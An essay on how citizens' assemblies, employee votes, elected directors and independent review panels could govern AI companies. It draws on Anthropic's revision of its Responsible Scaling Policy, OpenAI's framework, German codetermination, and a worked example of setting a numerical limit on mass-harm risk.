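In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) considered four jobs for a citizens’ assembly. Xiyue would let assemblies say what society values and how much risk it will bear, and later judge whether institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies would not choose the response to an emergency, but they could set limits in advance on what officials may do. Xiyue would leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to experts, because that work is urgent, needs specialised knowledge and may involve dangerous information.

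Xiyue's main example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals for cutting France's emissions. The government had already set the target, a cut of at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and asked the citizens how to reach it fairly. That is almost the reverse of letting citizens set the limit and experts work out how to meet it. The convention is a better precedent for the later review. Its members met again in February 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals, which embarrassed the government but did not oblige it to do anything.

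Setting limits for emergencies seems workable. An assembly could decide in advance that the engineer on duty may switch off the email assistant or restore an older version on her own, but may read customers' messages only if two colleagues agree. No list will cover every case. Arbitrum's token holders, for example, asked for written rules on acting in the name of someone else's account only after their council had done it. The assembly could therefore add a default for cases the rules don't mention, allowing staff to take reversible steps but requiring a named executive's approval for irreversible ones. It could also make emergency measures lapse after 14 days unless someone outside the response team renews them.

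Leaving diagnosis to experts makes sense during an emergency, but it complicates the later review. To judge the company's conduct, the assembly has to know why the assistant leaked messages, and the engineers who built it are usually best able to explain that. If they report that nobody could have foreseen the fault, the assembly will probably excuse the company. The assembly therefore needs a second diagnosis from investigators the company can't dismiss.

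### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described this as a binary trigger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which the company grades itself.

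Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relayed a report by TIME. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he started pushing for it in February 2025. He shared drafts privately, and staff debated whether the Roadmap would motivate the company as strongly as the old pledge. So some employees had a chance to comment, but there is no sign that they voted.

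Anthropic had time for a vote. Two months of deliberation would have lengthened the year-long process by about a sixth, or not at all if it had run alongside the drafting. Secrecy was hardly an obstacle, since the company was going to publish the policy anyway. Karnofsky considered the change urgent because the old rules were distorting the company's work every day, which would have been a reason to start the vote earlier rather than to skip it.

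Making sure that voters understood the question would have been harder. A ballot could have asked, "Should Anthropic keep its pledge to pause?" But the pledge had an escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Replying to the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Voters who didn't know about the footnote would have been defending a stronger pledge than Anthropic had made.

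Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because of the dropped pledge, but took a more positive view as they studied it, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports would make Anthropic more transparent. A ballot in the week of the announcement would have counted first reactions like theirs. Companies could already put such a question to hundreds of millions of people within a week, according to Landemore, but a few hundred people with a month to read and argue would probably give a more useful answer.

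The question also combined a forecast with a choice of values. Karnofsky predicted that some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Employees who follow the industry can judge that forecast better than most citizens can. But an expert's opinion deserves no extra weight on the choice that remained if he was right, which was whether a company should refuse to build a dangerous model that others will build anyway. The forecast and the choice of values should be separate questions on a ballot.

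### Who may change the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave changes to a small number of people, though they divide the work differently.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, or any of five senior officers, including the heads of preparedness and compliance |
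| Who approves it | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not clearly stated. The legal department oversees the process, and two boards see material changes "for oversight" |
| When the public sees it | On or before the day it takes effect | Within 30 days after a material update |
| Vote for staff or the public | None | None |

More people can propose a change at OpenAI, but Anthropic's board has a clearer power to refuse one. Neither company promises to publish a draft and wait for comments, though Anthropic's experience suggests that they should. One threshold in version 3.0 of its policy concerned AI that could fit two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified on 2 April that it meant the first. With a month for comments, it could have fixed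 the wording before the policy took effect. A company could also let any 100 employees put an amendment to the board, which would have to publish its answer.

Employees could not sensibly vote on every change. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy in April and May 2026, and most of the changes were small. One solution would be to require a vote to loosen a rule but not to tighten one. This would partly answer critics who complain that Anthropic can change its commitments at any time. Version 3.0 would have been a difficult case because it removed a pledge and added new reports. An independent reviewer would have had to identify the parts that loosened the policy, so that people could vote on those alone.

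Karnofsky would probably find even this too rigid. He wants some friction when a company revises its policy, but less than there was in 2025. In his view, a company that binds itself to the wrong safeguard wastes effort that could have reduced more risk elsewhere. He worried, for example, that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of model weights had drawn attention away from duller security work that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. A company could reduce this problem by asking people to vote on how much risk to accept and leaving engineers to choose the safeguards.

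### A limit on mass harm

An assembly could adopt a rule that bars developers from releasing a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing, within a year, to an incident that kills more than 50 people. OpenAI's framework uses the same number of deaths to define severe harm but sets no numerical limit on the probability. The company weighs the evidence in what it calls a "holistic judgment".

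The assembly can choose the number of deaths, the period and the acceptable probability. It can also decide whether large benefits would justify a higher probability, and whether a company may excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival already sells one. Specialists then have to estimate each model's risk.

For instance, two biosecurity specialists might agree that 10 people a year would seriously try to make a biological weapon with the model's help, and that 2% of them would get past its safeguards. But the first thinks 1 in 1,000 of those would succeed because of the model, and the second thinks 1 in 10,000. The first specialist's estimates give a total risk of 1 in 5,000 (10 × 0.02 × 0.001), which is twice the limit, while the second's give 1 in 50,000, which is well within it.

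The company might average the two estimates. The ordinary average is about 1 in 9,100, which is too high for the company to release the model. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1 in 15,800, which is low enough. (The estimates are invented, but specialists could easily disagree by a factor of ten.) An obscure choice of method would then decide the release, unless the assembly had said beforehand what to do when specialists disagree. It could, for example, require the company to use the highest credible estimate. Most people could make that choice about how cautious to be after seeing one worked example. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown similar caution, each applying stricter safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

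The assembly would also have to say whether the limit covers each model or the whole industry. If five developers each release four models a year, and every model carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 1 in 500. If the voters meant to accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for the whole industry, each release could carry a risk of only 1 in 200,000.

Nobody could check such estimates against experience. If a developer released 100 models that were each ten times as dangerous as the rule allows, there would still be a 90% chance that none of them caused a disaster. Tests are only of limited help. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Longer laboratory studies have also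 been ambiguous, and by the time researchers finish them, more powerful models are available.

The assembly could instead set a limit on something testers can measure, such as the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. An outsider could check that fairly quickly, but the company might improve its score on the test without making the model much safer. Using both limits would be better, with the measured one as the minimum and the estimated one as a reason to look further.

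A strict limit can also influence the people who measure against it. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. He concluded that the policy should stop attaching such severe consequences to the finding. Another solution is to have somebody else make the finding, so an assembly that sets a limit should also decide who produces the estimates, and exclude anyone who would lose money or a promotion if the release were late.

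### Electing the people who decide

Even if voters write the rules carefully, somebody has to apply them to cases that nobody foresaw. Voters could choose that person, or some of the directors above that person.

German law already gives employees some say over who runs their company and over some of its rules. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top managers. The chair, who normally represents the shareholders, has a second vote in a tie. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, employee representatives hold a third of the seats. Staff can also elect a works council, which has little influence over strategy, but managers need its consent for certain workplace rules, including the use of software that monitors employees. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work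 and have AI search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. A works council at such a company could insist that managers not use those records to find out who had complained to a regulator, but it could also delay a useful safeguard.

In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed the research on codetermination, as this sharing of authority is known. Most studies of individual firms found no effect or small positive effects on workers and firms, though the evidence did not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability. The three economists also compared countries before and after reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and found no effect on the economy as a whole. They suggested that the effects were limited because the laws give workers little real authority, and because countries with such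 laws already had strong unions and a good deal of informal consultation.

One of the better studies, by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), compared German stock corporations founded shortly before and after a reform in August 1994. The reform freed new corporations from having to give workers a third of the board seats, but older ones still had to. The researchers found no difference in wages and, if anything, slightly more investment in the companies with worker directors.

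These results suggest that elected directors don't paralyse a company, but they give no reason to expect safer decisions, because the studies measured wages, investment and productivity. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Elected directors can't object to something they don't know about, and workers at a car company have as much reason as its shareholders to want the cars to sell.

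The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies, is more enthusiastic and describes codetermination as a great success in Germany. It suggests giving worker-run committees a say in decisions usually left to management. It also suggests that a rotating council of experts and members of the public could hold a board seat, and that separate "evaluation juries" could score how serious a test result is. The project argues for these juries because experts find it hard to say when a model's effects on society become unacceptable, yet it would fill the juries with experts. Lay members would be more useful for that question, as long as experts explained what the result meant.

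The Collective Intelligence Project's example of employee power is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021. The votes still depend on how many shares each person owns, so a founder who works there can outvote hundreds of laboratory staff. An AI developer that wanted to hear from its staff would do better to give each employee one vote for a director. The project acknowledges that employees may lack information and can't be relied on to serve the public when a few of them stand to make a great deal of money. These are reasons to give employees some of the board seats but not most.

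The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors. They don't gain from an early launch, but neither staff nor the public elect them. Under the original 2023 arrangement, Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who would then choose their successors. If the trustees became too friendly with management, nobody outside could replace them. A citizens' assembly could choose one or two of the five or so trustees from a list of qualified candidates. This would give outsiders some say in who the trustees are without giving shareholders control of the company.

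Two elected directors on a board of nine would seldom change the result of a vote. They would matter mainly because they could see the board's papers, question executives and record a dissent. They would have to keep most of what they learned confidential, so staff should not expect regular reports from them. Their influence would also depend on whether the board makes decisions about model releases. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Without such a rule, elected directors might hear of a release only after the chief executive had decided on it.

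Elected directors may know little about AI, but so do some directors whom shareholders choose. Boards hire advisers to deal with this, and elected directors should have a budget to hire their own instead of relying on management's. Assemblies also use experts. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the researcher Baobao Zhang described plans for an American assembly on AI risk in which expert witnesses would write short memos and answer questions. Members would not have to pass a test before voting, but her team would survey them before and after to see how much they had learned. An AI developer could publish a similar survey. If members learned almost nothing, the board would have good reason to give their recommendations less weight.

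A test for candidates would be harder to justify. Whoever wrote it could use it to exclude critics, and a director who represents the public doesn't need to be able to train a model. A test makes more sense for a panel that checks probability estimates, because a member who can't follow the calculations can't help check them.

### What a review panel would need

A panel reviewing a decision afterwards has to know what the decision-makers knew at the time. It needs the test results, the count of recommendations, the probability estimates and the reasons for overruling anyone, all written down before the outcome was known. The participants in the Tumbler Ridge case now disagree about who overruled whom, and a panel could establish little from their memories alone. The company should have to keep these records for several years, and to preserve everything from the first sign of an incident.

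Anthropic has already worked out many of the details for external reviews of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation must not own a financial interest in the company, and neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic. The reviewers get a report from which Anthropic has removed only what the law or its legal rights require, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

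These terms are good, but they apply mainly to a document the company has written. A panel on conduct would also have to read the underlying records and interview employees without their managers present. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its procedures, but that check does not cover whether its decisions were good. In 2024 the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. A check on procedure would easily catch the delay, but a reviewer would need to understand the tests to spot the missing techniques, which matter much more.

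Karnofsky gave two reasons for moving slowly on outside review. Reviewers who criticise a company unfairly do a lot of damage, because they have seen private evidence and the company can't easily answer in public. Independent reviewers are also scarce. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations, and some may become major donors to the non-profits that could do the reviewing. Letting the company publish a reply alongside the report would reduce the first problem. A panel could help with the second by combining specialists with citizens chosen by lot, who are unlikely to know anyone at the company or to want a grant.

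The panel should have some effect on people's jobs, or executives could wait for the news coverage to end. It probably shouldn't dismiss anyone itself, because the same people would then investigate, judge and punish. It could instead have the right to make the board vote on an executive's dismissal within 30 days and publish the board's reasons. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but they could not make the decision last when staff had seen no evidence for it. An independent report might have convinced the employees that the dismissal was justified, or convinced the directors that their case was too weak. Executives under review should not be able to appoint or remove panel members.

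The panel should also review decisions that turned out well. Suppose a chief executive would gain $50 million from releasing a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and would lose $500 million if the board dismissed him for recklessness. If the panel acts only after disasters, his expected loss is $500,000, a hundredth of his gain. If it examines one release in five, chosen at random, and always recognises recklessness, his expected loss is about $100 million. Real panels would miss some reckless decisions, but even if they missed almost half of those they examined, he would still expect to lose money by taking the risk.

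Even frequent reviews can't undo a disaster or recall published weights, so someone has to check that the company has followed the rules before it takes any step it can't reverse. For example, the panel could examine a month of records from a limited release before the company publishes the weights. The Collective Intelligence Project's "golden share" could serve the same purpose. It would let an outside organisation stop the company, but only for specific breaches of its mission. If exceeding the assembly's limit counted as a breach, the holder could block a release whose estimated risk was above 1 in 10,000 without having to decide whether the model was worth releasing. The holder would need to see the estimates before the launch, and the company would have to accept an outsider's reading of them.
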